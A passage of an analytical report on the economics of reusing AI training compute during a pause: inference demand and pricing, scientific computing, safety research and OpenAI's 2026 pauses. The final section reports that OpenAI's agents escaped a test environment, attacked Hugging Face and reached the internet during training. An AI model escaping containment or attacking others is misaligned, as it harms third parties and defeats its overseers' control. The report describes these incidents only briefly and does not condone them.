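*Time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B*

The two are equal at about 870 users, when the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second. With 200 users it produces about 210,000 but costs the same to rent. Real racks are slower, but they also need large batches. A developer with too few customers to fill all its racks would do better to fill some and switch off the rest than to spread its customers across all of them.

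Coding agents put more strain on memory because they carry a long history from one step to the next. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes how operators use specialized software to move part of the cache that stores this history to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

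Older chips can serve far fewer coding agents with the same amount of power. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, and 2,600 for the older H200. If a developer trains on its newest chips, a pause would therefore free the ones most useful for serving agents.

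Inference would leave most of the cluster's fast network unused, since a copy of the model fits in one rack. The site needs a reliable internet connection instead, but text uses little bandwidth. At four characters per token, a rack producing 400,000 tokens a second sends out less than 2 megabytes a second.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows that one developer's cluster can serve another's customers. SpaceX trains its Grok models on its Colossus machines. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the company expected to have more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1 within the month. TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity* described them as a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s. According to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote that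 the company would use them for inference. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while capacity built up, so SpaceX waited about two months for its full income. A developer serving its own models on its own machines should need less time, because it wouldn't have to find a tenant.

### Distance, security and reliability

A data center's distance from its users adds little delay. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a site 2,000 kilometers away adds roughly 20 milliseconds to each round trip. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes nearly half a minute at 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest acceptable speed. Demirer and colleagues found that a 10% longer wait for an answer to begin went with 1% to 3% less use of a provider. If customers already wait a second, an extra 20 milliseconds would reduce use of the provider by less than 1%.

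Long agent tasks are well suited to remote sites. An agent that spends two hours repairing software and exchanges 500 messages with the data center would finish ten seconds later there. Batch jobs, such as classifying a million documents, can wait for hours, so they can also run at night on machines held in reserve for the daytime peak. But developers usually sell batch work at a discount. Live voice conversations need faster responses, so they are better kept closer to users.

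Rules about where data is kept can be harder to overcome than network delay. Anthropic says that customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need infrastructure in their own region to comply with such rules. A European bank bound by one could not use a freed cluster in Tennessee, however short the delay.

Inference also needs more reliable data centers than training does. A training run can restart from its last saved state after a failure, but a customer whose request fails may switch providers. Operators therefore need backup power or spare machines at another site. Security is another problem, because a site that served only the developer's own researchers would now handle many customers' private data. If the developer rented its machines to a rival, the rival would have to store its model there, where someone might steal it. This risk does not rule out such deals, since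 Anthropic was willing to run Claude in SpaceX's data centers.

### How short of capacity developers were in 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic was struggling to meet developers' needs and had strictly limited use, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). After it made the Colossus deal with SpaceX, it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers and removed a lower limit at peak times. In July, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company would spend $220 billion that year and still not have enough capacity to meet demand, according to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*.

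In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing ones, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Its cheaper plans stayed open, as did its API, through which other companies' software uses its models.

The freeze is good evidence of unmet demand because each new subscriber would have paid another $200 a month. Raising the limits on a flat-rate plan brings in no extra money directly, though it may help keep subscribers. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people it turned away. In the low case, its final training runs use about $200 million of compute a month, and a million new Pro subscribers would bring in that much revenue. OpenAI would need more than 10 million new subscribers to match the $2.1 billion a month that a scope 2 pause would free there.

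Cloud companies' order backlogs, such as CoreWeave's $104 billion, are weaker evidence of demand for inference than they seem, because orders from developers such as Anthropic are partly for training. In a scope 2 pause, where all frontier developers stop research training, those developers would be looking for other uses for the machines they had ordered for it.

Epoch AI estimated that Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, and that demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion. These ranges overlap too much to establish a general shortage, but a shortage is plausible for agents that work with very long prompts.

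The upper end of the demand range assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as the Apple engineers with the largest token budgets, who are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day. About 14 million engineers would then spend $4.2 billion a day. Few employers would pay that much, so the upper end better represents what engineers might use if somebody else paid for it.

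Epoch AI also found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, had grown about tenfold in a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. This gap doesn't necessarily show a worsening shortage, because providers did process all those tokens, perhaps by using smaller models. Tenfold growth is therefore a doubtful measure of demand for frontier models at a fixed price, as Epoch AI partly concedes.

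By late autumn, the shortage showed signs of easing. The Information had described unsold Nvidia servers and falling rents. Willison noted that OpenAI and Anthropic priced GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, their newest models, 20% below the previous versions. A company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to cut prices, unless its costs have fallen or it fears losing customers to a rival.

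*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) recommends that developers move compute from training to inference, but warns that this may fail as a business strategy. Companies are turning to cheaper open-weight models and restricting their employees' use of AI. Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineering staff from using advanced AI tools. Spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, leveled off at about 11% of the revenue from Anthropic's tools.

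### Gartner's forecast of a shortfall

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecast in October that revenue would fall far short of the cost of data centers under construction and planned. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion, or 42% of that.

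The $4.9 trillion shortfall is partly due to where Gartner stops counting. A data center that opens in 2030 will earn most of its income later, but its owner will already have paid for it. Gartner expects annual spending to approach $2 trillion by then, so a large share of the machines would be nearly new. It also thinks owners could reach the 12% return by the end of 2032 at the earliest, so much of the missing revenue may arrive later.

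Gartner's forecast is compatible with a shortage in 2026, because supply could overtake demand after that. But it makes a long pause look riskier. If owners were struggling to fill new data centers, developers that released research machines would add to the surplus. A frontier developer that serves its own customers would be somewhat better placed than a company that rents out data centers, because Gartner expects no more than 30% of spending on AI software and services to reach the data centers. The rest would go to companies that sell models and applications.

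### How far better software eases the shortage

Developers can also serve more customers without adding machines. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore did about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier, because of better chips and software. OpenAI's Sol model contributed by rewriting some of the software that runs on the company's chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*.

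If demand at current prices really were growing tenfold a year and supply grew 3.4-fold, demand would absorb a one-time doubling of inference capacity in about eight months. If supply grew 4.6-fold, this would take about eleven months. More efficient serving would slow the growth of a shortage without ending it. But if demand also grew 4.6-fold, it would only keep pace with supply and would never absorb the extra capacity at current prices.

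During a pause, better software would make it harder to fill the freed machines. A developer might reassign some of its training engineers to making inference cheaper, and each improvement would increase the number of tokens it could sell. A year of gains at the recent rate, combined with twice as many machines, would multiply output by about 3.5. Customers would benefit, but revenue would rise only if lower prices led them to increase their use by a larger factor than prices fell.

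### What extra supply does to the price

Price elasticity of demand measures how strongly customers respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut increases use by about 2%. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price and freed machines double the supply of inference, the price has to fall until customers use twice as much:

*New price ÷ old price = 2^(−1/e)*

*New revenue ÷ old revenue = 2 × 2^(−1/e) = 2^(1 − 1/e)*

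If use doubles at an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by three-quarters and the industry's revenue halves. At an elasticity of 1, the price halves and revenue does not change. At an elasticity of 2, revenue rises by 41%.

One developer's pause would hardly affect the price of inference because it would add little to supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's final training runs would have taken about 84,000 H100 equivalents in the low case. The five leading developers would have had about 3 million for inference if they devoted half of their compute to it. OpenAI's freed machines would have increased that supply by less than 3%, and even at an elasticity of 0.5 the price would have fallen by only about 5%. In the high case, supply would have risen by 18% and the price would have fallen by nearly 30%. But the high case assumes all five devote only about a quarter of their compute to serving customers,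 and neither case counts other companies' inference.

In a scope 2 pause, by contrast, if every developer spends half of its compute on research and moves all of that to customers, their inference capacity doubles. If research takes 74%, capacity nearly quadruples. Smaller providers would share the effect of this extra supply if customers treated their models as good substitutes, because the increase would then be a smaller part of a larger market. Lisk (2026) found that customers do so only to a limited extent. In data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, users switched much more readily among open-weight models or among proprietary ones than between the two groups. Frontier developers would therefore mostly compete for one another's customers.

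Unmet demand would make the price fall less. If customers would buy 50% more than they can get at today's price and capacity doubled, the first half of the added capacity would serve customers already waiting, and only the rest would need a lower price to attract buyers. If *u* is the amount customers want at the old price divided by the amount they can get, the price after a doubling is (2 ÷ *u*)^(−1/*e*) times its old level, for any *u* up to 2.

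| Elasticity | Price, no unmet demand | Revenue, no unmet demand | Price, 50% unmet demand | Revenue, 50% unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 56% | 113% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 150% |
| 2 | 71% | 141% | 87% | 173% |

(All figures are percentages of the level before the pause.)

A developer that counted only the income from its freed machines would overestimate how much it had recovered. At an elasticity of 1 with no unmet demand, those machines would earn half the old price. But the machines already serving customers would also earn half as much as before, so the industry's total revenue would not rise.

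Society would do better than the industry, because customers keep whatever they save from lower prices. The extra work is worth at least what customers pay for it, and most would have paid more. With no unmet demand, the extra work would be worth an average of 50% of the old price at a demand elasticity of 0.5, 69% at 1 and 83% at 2.

### How strongly customers respond to price

Demirer and colleagues studied daily prices and usage on OpenRouter in 2025. They compared providers that offered the same open-weight model at different prices, to separate the effect of price from that of quality. A provider whose price was 1% lower had about 1.1% more use. An analyst writing as whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, found a similar price elasticity on OpenRouter, almost exactly 1, but price explained only 18% of the variation in a given model's use.

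These estimates are too high for a pause that affects the whole market. A customer who moves from one provider to another adds to the second provider's sales without increasing total use. Demirer and colleagues say the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller than their estimates. They give no figure, so 0.5 is only a plausible guess. They also note that companies may take time to decide how to use AI, which would make demand respond more strongly over years than over days.

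OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 are a more dramatic example. From July 30, OpenRouter customers paid 60% less for OpenAI's Terra model and 90% less for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that average daily use over the promotion was 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna. Taken at face value, these numbers imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1.

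Both models were less than three weeks old when the promotion began, so their use would probably have grown without it. Their use was also 38% higher in the six days after the promotion than during it, which a discount cannot explain. About three-quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other developers, although use of those developers' models still rose slightly. Some of the extra use was probably new, but much of it could have come from customers who would otherwise have chosen a competitor.

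For a pause of a few months, an elasticity between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable. A higher elasticity is more likely over several years, when companies could build products around cheap inference. MacCarthy and Klaus's examples of companies limiting their use of AI suggest that some would spend less if prices fell.

### The price at which owners switch off

Owners will keep renting out machines until the rent falls to the costs they could avoid by switching them off. One estimate from an online forum puts this floor at 20% to 30% of the price that would repay construction. It assumes that running a data center over its life adds 10% to 20% to the cost of building it. Running costs would then be 9% to 17% of the total, so the estimate appears to leave a generous margin for other expenses.

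The figures for an idle gigawatt suggest a floor nearer 10%. Running costs (electricity, upkeep and staff) make up between 10% and 13% of the carrying cost in the low, middle and high cases. According to Epoch AI, the site Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. Under the middle case's assumptions, running costs would be 11% of the site's total cost.

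Electricity would also be a small expense relative to the rent in SpaceX's contract with Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* puts SpaceX's existing capacity at a gigawatt. Even if Anthropic used all of it, the electricity would cost between $49 million and $110 million a month, or 4% to 9% of Anthropic's $1.25 billion monthly rent.

The price floor for staying open could be even lower for an owner with minimum demand charges. In the middle case, such an owner would save only about 3% of the carrying cost by shutting down, since most upkeep and staff costs would continue. But an owner without existing customers would have to pay for sales and support, which would raise the floor.

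If inference prices fall, older chips may stop covering their electricity much sooner than newer ones. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt costs about $61,000 a month. On Artificial Analysis's test, this is about $1 a month for each agent that GB300s can serve at once, but $23 for each agent on H200s. A price that just covered the full carrying cost of a GB300 site, about $15 per agent in the middle case, would not cover the electricity for H200s. Rents for H200s and newer chips differ much less than these electricity costs do, presumably because owners use older chips for smaller models or less demanding work.

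At the floor price, an owner is no better off renting machines out than leaving them idle. If the floor is 11% of the full price and the elasticity is 0.5, supply would have to triple before owners began switching machines off. A scope 2 pause could go past that point if research takes 74% of developers' compute, because the price would fall to 7% of the full price if no machines were switched off.

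### How much of the cost inference could recover

A developer that paused alone in 2026 could probably have recovered most of the carrying cost by renting out its capacity. SpaceX's rent from Anthropic would be 136% of the carrying cost of a gigawatt in the middle case and 81% in the high case, even if Anthropic used the entire gigawatt. Anthropic uses less than that because SpaceX also trains its own models there. But the contract was signed during a severe shortage, and SpaceX has since cut its rents for Blackwell chips.

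A reasonable range for scope 1 is 60% to 100%. The lower figure fits a three-month pause in which the machines earn nothing for the first month and then cover their full cost, less a little for sales and support. It also fits a developer that starts serving its own customers at once but sells only about two-thirds of the available hours. A longer pause would bring the rate nearer to 100%, because setup would take up a smaller share of the time. The rate could exceed 100% if rents stayed well above the cost of the machines.

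For scope 2, the range depends mostly on elasticity and unmet demand. The estimates below assume that inference capacity doubles and that, before the pause, inference revenue just covered the cost of the machines. They subtract 5% of the carrying cost to cover sales and support. The low case uses an elasticity of 0.5 with no unmet demand. The middle case keeps that elasticity but adds 50% unmet demand, and the high case raises the elasticity to 1.

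| Recovery rate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Scope 2, freed machines only | 20% | 51% | 70% |
| Scope 2, after lost income on existing inference machines | −55% | 8% | 45% |

The last row applies to the industry's total bill. A negative rate means customers would pay less in total than before for twice as much inference. No single developer could prevent this by holding its machines back, because its rivals would still use theirs to supply the market.

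Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI currently earns about twice as much from serving its GPT models as it spends on serving them. If that were true of the whole industry, every change in revenue would be twice as large relative to the cost of the machines. The middle rate in the last row would rise from 8% to about 20%, and the low rate would fall from −55% to −105%.

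## Scientific computing, safety research and other uses

A scope 2 pause could free more machines than inference customers would pay for. Developers might then offer some of the surplus to scientists, their own safety researchers, or companies with other computing work. The chips suit some of this work much better than the rest, and the people who could make the best use of them often have little money.

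### Why many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. The 64-bit format, called double precision, keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. An 8-bit format can represent at most 256 values, so it keeps little more than one digit. Such coarse rounding works for AI models because each result combines thousands of products whose errors largely cancel.

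Low-precision arithmetic is too inaccurate for many simulations. A climate model advances through many small time steps, each starting from the rounded results of the last, so the errors can build up. Subtracting nearly equal numbers can also cause large errors. Suppose a chemist calculates a binding energy as the difference between two totals, 76,432.817 and 76,432.809. The answer is 0.008, but a machine that keeps four significant digits rounds both totals to 76,430 and returns zero.

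Nvidia's recent chips devote less and less hardware to 64-bit calculations. The table gives rated speeds for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 64-bit | 8-bit integer | 8-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| B200 | about 40 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| GB300 | 1.4 | 166 | about 5,000 |

The H100 does 8-bit work about 30 times as fast as 64-bit work, and the GB300 about 3,600 times as fast. Google's TPUs have no 64-bit units at all. In a pause, a developer that trains on its newest chips would therefore free the ones least suited to traditional 64-bit simulation.

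### Building 64-bit results from 8-bit parts

Programmers can get around this with the Ozaki scheme, a 2012 method for producing 64-bit results on low-precision hardware. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, notes that the scheme has already outperformed the built-in 64-bit units on chips with fast 8-bit integer arithmetic.

The basic version works like long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers. To multiply 4,728 by 3,165, a program splits them into 47 and 28, and 31 and 65. The machine calculates 47 × 31, 47 × 65, 28 × 31 and 28 × 65. The program then adds the four products, each with the right number of zeros, and gets exactly 14,964,120. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, so it splits into about eight pieces of seven bits each. Multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of another takes 64 small products, although a program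 can skip the least significant ones.

A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs fewer products because it works with remainders. To multiply 7 by 8, for example, a program can find the remainders of the answer when divided by 3, 5 and 7. They are 2, 1 and 0, and 56 is the only whole number below 105 (3 × 5 × 7) that leaves all three. Each remainder is small enough for a low-precision unit to handle.

Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *EmuGEMM*, measured the speed of this emulation. Their program multiplied double-precision matrices of complex numbers up to 2.3 times as fast as Nvidia's standard routine on Hopper, the H100's generation, and up to 5.5 times as fast on Blackwell. But it relies on 8-bit integers, and Nvidia has cut integer speed in the GB300 and in its next generation, Rubin. Uchino and Ozaki (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8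 Quantization*, therefore adapted the method to 8-bit floating-point units, which are still fast. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) uses a model of the GB300, not a test, to calculate a ceiling of 135 trillion operations a second for emulation on that chip. This is nearly 100 times the chip's own 64-bit speed and twice the H100's.

Emulation helps only with multiplying matrices, and many simulations spend most of their time on something else. LineShine, a Chinese machine, leads the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers with 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18 operations a second) on the Linpack test, which consists largely of matrix multiplication. It also came first on a second test, which resembles simulations where each point interacts only with its neighbors, but reached only 0.022 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). In such simulations, the processors spend most of their time waiting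 for data from memory.

A GB300's memory delivers about 8 terabytes a second, or a trillion 64-bit numbers. The chip can do 1.4 trillion operations a second on them, little more than one for each number it reads. That is enough for some simulations. Programs that do dozens of operations on each number without multiplying matrices would run much better on an H100.

Some problems need 64-bit accuracy only at the end. A mixed-precision version of Linpack lets a machine do most of the work in lower precision and then correct the answer. The American supercomputer El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on it, about nine times its ordinary Linpack score, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). LineShine, which has no special hardware for low precision, reached only 3.6 times its ordinary score, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the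 TOP500 and it did it without GPUs*.

### Scientific models that suit AI chips

AI-based science avoids most of these problems. A simulation calculates tomorrow's weather from physical equations, whereas an AI model learns from past weather and predicts the result directly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a model called Aardvark Weather replaced the whole chain of calculations in a conventional forecast. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, is another example. Both models are neural networks, so they run well in low precision.

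A finished scientific model often needs far less computing than the simulation it replaces, so running it would not occupy many clusters. Training new models would take more computing, and the wording of a pause would determine whether it was allowed. A ban on training frontier models would not apply to protein models, but a limit on the number of operations in any training run could apply to the largest of them.

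A lack of data would also limit how much science could gain from the freed chips. The clearest successes so far have come in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology and materials science. Fields that lack measurements would still have to collect them.

### One gigawatt beside the public supercomputers

A single large AI site would be enormous by the standards of public science. *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that LineShine draws about 42.2 megawatts, so a gigawatt could power about 24 of them. The comparison below uses the earlier estimate of 760,000 H100s per gigawatt and assumes two kilowatts for each GB300, including its share of the servers and cooling. The total for the 500 ranked machines comes from *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026).

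| 64-bit speed | Exaflops |
|---|---|
| El Capitan, measured | 1.8 |
| LineShine, measured | 2.2 |
| All 500 machines in the November 2026 ranking, measured | 19.6 |
| One gigawatt of GB300s, built-in units | 0.7 |
| One gigawatt of H100s, rated | 51 |
| One gigawatt of GB300s, emulation ceiling | 68 |

Supercomputers typically reach about two-thirds of their rated speed on Linpack. Even at that fraction, a gigawatt of H100s would outperform the entire TOP500 list by about 70%. A gigawatt of GB300s would be slower than El Capitan alone unless they emulated double-precision arithmetic.

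The gap between public and private computing is also growing. Only 27 new machines joined the November list, the fewest ever, and the combined speed of all the machines on it rose by 4.4% in six months. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI.

### Who would pay for the science

Two American programs could plausibly use some of the machines. The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up research with supercomputers from national laboratories and private companies. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which has run as a pilot since 2024, gives academic researchers access to computing. The task force that designed NAIRR recommended a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $36 million a month.

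In the middle case worked out earlier, a gigawatt has a carrying cost of $919 million a month, including $88 million for electricity, upkeep and staff. NAIRR's whole recommended budget would cover these running costs for about 0.4 gigawatts. A scope 2 pause would free roughly ten times that capacity, measured in H100s.

If a government paid the running costs of one gigawatt and nothing towards the chips and buildings, the developer would recover just under 10% of its carrying cost. It would lose $831 million a month, compared with $889 million if it switched the site off. A scope 2 pause frees at least $5 billion of computing a month, so a payment of that size would raise the recovery rate for the whole pause by less than 2 percentage points.

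Shutting down the site would save only $30 million a month. If no better use is available, the research is therefore worthwhile for society as long as its results are worth more than that saving plus the cost of supporting the scientists. A discovery could easily be worth many times as much and still earn the developer nothing.

### Whether scientists are short of computing

Extra machines would help most in fields where a shortage of computing limits research. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain and examined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

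More chips will not test a hypothesis that needs a laboratory experiment. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still constrained by tasks AI may not yet be very good at. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise describes checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck. Using a gigawatt of power to run AI agents that propose more hypotheses could lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

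This evidence is weaker for scientists whose experiments are calculations. A materials researcher might simulate a million compounds and send only the best ten to the laboratory, which would shorten the queue there. The survey also relies on researchers' own reports of their productivity, and Google, which co-ran it, sells AI tools. The survey gives reason to doubt that science could use several gigawatts of computing, but some fields could still use far more than they have.

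### How much computing safety research could use

Safety researchers could start quickly because they already work on the same machines. They test models for dangerous behavior, study what happens inside a model as it answers, and deliberately train small models with faults to see whether they can detect the faults. A strict pause might prohibit training these small models. OpenAI gave safety work priority when it paused training in 2026.

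Safety work used 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, by the company's own measurement. Applied to its estimated research spending, that share comes to $100 million to $145 million of computing a month. Safety work would have to expand nearly 17-fold to fill all of Anthropic's research machines. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible within a year. Some researchers have proposed spending at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If Anthropic gave safety a third of its research compute, the other two-thirds would still need another use.

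Gan models what the extra computing might achieve. In the model, a developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the chance of losing control of AI. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since developers also learn from studying the models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If *s* is that share in percent, then:

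*Speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5)*

Doubling the share of compute used for safety research from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan finds that raising the share to nearly 15% by taking compute from customers reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third of compute in safety and then tapering off reduces it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. The 75% starting figure is a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario. With a starting figure of 25%, the tapered plan reduces the probability to 14%.

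The same equations can describe a short pause. Gan sets the overall rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety's share unchanged, would reduce the 75% to 40%. At that rate, what is learned during a three-month pause would reduce the danger at each later stage as follows:

| Safety's share of compute | Speed of learning | Reduction in later danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 23% |
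| 15% | 1.4 | 30% |
| 55% | 2.2 | 43% |

In the last row, all the machines used for capability research move to safety research. Safety researchers then have 11 times as much compute but learn only about twice as fast. If nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, they would learn just 23% faster. Nobody has measured these returns, so the table shows what Gan's assumptions imply, not what a real pause would achieve. It does suggest that the first extra machines would be much more useful than the last.

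Much of Gan's paper is about whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends partly on how much of the freed compute customers could use. In a scope 2 pause, capability research has already stopped, so a machine assigned to safety research costs the developer only the income it would have earned elsewhere. That income could be close to the full market rent in a scope 1 pause, but very little in a scope 2 pause if there is a glut of compute because every developer has stopped.

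Developers would have to pay for most safety research during a pause themselves. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan notes that the agreement reserves no compute for safety research. Auditors would also find it hard to tell which work counts as safety research, because some of it makes models more capable.

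### Rendering, recommendations and smaller models

Rendering, the calculation of images for films and visual effects, suits these machines poorly. Nvidia's H100 lacks the hardware that traces rays of light, although general-purpose rendering programs can still run on it. The market is probably also too small. A studio that spent $100 million a year on rendering would cover less than 1% of the carrying cost of one gigawatt of capacity.

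Recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see, could use more of the freed machines. Google and Meta already run these systems on a very large scale and could move machines to them without finding an outside customer. A small improvement in advertising could be worth a lot to either company, but the gain from each additional machine presumably shrinks, and both could already have used more of their chips this way before a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business.

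Companies that build smaller models for video, biology or robotics might rent some of the rest. Based on Epoch AI's figures, users other than the five leading developers had between 6 million and 10 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. The 3 million freed in the low case of a scope 2 pause would increase that by 30% to 50%. If these users' computing were tripling every year, like the world's, they would need that much more within three to five months. But they have presumably already ordered machines for much of that growth, and would have to cancel or delay those orders to rent the freed ones.

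A customer outside the agreement could defeat the purpose of the pause by renting enough machines to train a frontier model. To prevent this, developers might have to limit how much they rent to any one customer or monitor what customers do with the machines. Either would reduce the developers' income.

### What happened to Ethereum's mining machines

The cryptocurrency Ethereum is a precedent for many machines losing their main use on the same day. Until September 15, 2022, its miners used graphics chips to solve puzzles in return for new coins. Ethereum then switched to a system that needs no mining, a change called the Merge. In *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) traced where the machines went by measuring how much computing power other cryptocurrencies gained. They converted between the different kinds of puzzle using the speeds of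 12 common chips, and chose the conversion that gave the lowest estimate.

At the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power had moved to other coins, nearly two-thirds of it to Ethereum Classic. Most of the power that had moved soon left. After more than five months, the extra power on the five main alternatives equaled at least 12% of what Ethereum had used.

Even the machines that stayed busy earned very little. Each cryptocurrency issues a roughly fixed number of new coins an hour, so additional miners mostly divide the same income. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* described rewards on Ethereum Classic falling from about 58 cents to just over one cent. Five months later, a given amount of computing on the alternative coins earned about an eighth of what it had earned on Ethereum. If 12% of the machines earned an eighth of their old income, other coins replaced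 only about 1.5% of the income Ethereum's miners had lost. Much of that came at the expense of people already mining those coins.

Some owners tried AI instead. According to InvestorPlace, HIVE planned to use its 38,000 Ethereum chips for cloud services, and Hut 8 planned to use 180 machines for AI and similar work. If each chip made 60 million guesses a second, a typical speed, Ethereum's miners had about 15 million chips, and HIVE owned about a quarter of 1% of them. Kiffer and colleagues found that both companies later reported major losses, though they had other mining businesses too. Other owners rented out their chips through online marketplaces or kept mining at a loss, some because they hoped prices would rise and some because they wanted the heat. Nobody has established what share of the displaced chips found work that covered its costs.

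Frontier developers would have better options than Ethereum's miners had. The miners mostly owned consumer graphics cards with too little memory for large AI models, whereas a training cluster can serve paying AI customers almost immediately. Developers can also attract new uses for AI by lowering prices, while miners could not increase the total number of coins available to them. But miners had years of warning, because Ethereum's developers announced the switch away from mining long in advance and repeatedly postponed it. A pause that followed an accident might give AI developers no time to find customers before their machines went idle.

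## What happened when OpenAI paused training in 2026

OpenAI paused part of its frontier training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for up to 11 days in September. Both pauses were close to scope 1, where one developer stops its largest training runs while its rivals carry on. They are the best-documented training pauses, but OpenAI has not published a dollar cost for either.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another agent got onto the internet during training. OpenAI paused training after each incident to strengthen its security.

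### What stopped and what kept running

OpenAI described its summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold when it published the post.

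OpenAI continued most of its other work during the pause, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. It let paused jobs resume one at a time, after checking that each was secure, and moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first. A significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

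The pause therefore disrupted more computing than its official length of two weeks suggests. If, for illustration, the paused jobs came back at a steady rate over the following four weeks, OpenAI would lose another two weeks' worth of that work, doubling the loss. The same slow restart after a three-month pause would add only about 15% to the loss.

The September pause covered more. OpenAI first stopped the training run in which the agent had escaped. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any inference in which they used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An OpenAI employee quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) wrote that all inference for these models had stopped. He probably meant internal inference, because KSL's *OpenAI resumes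 frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that RL training and internal inference resumed on October 1.

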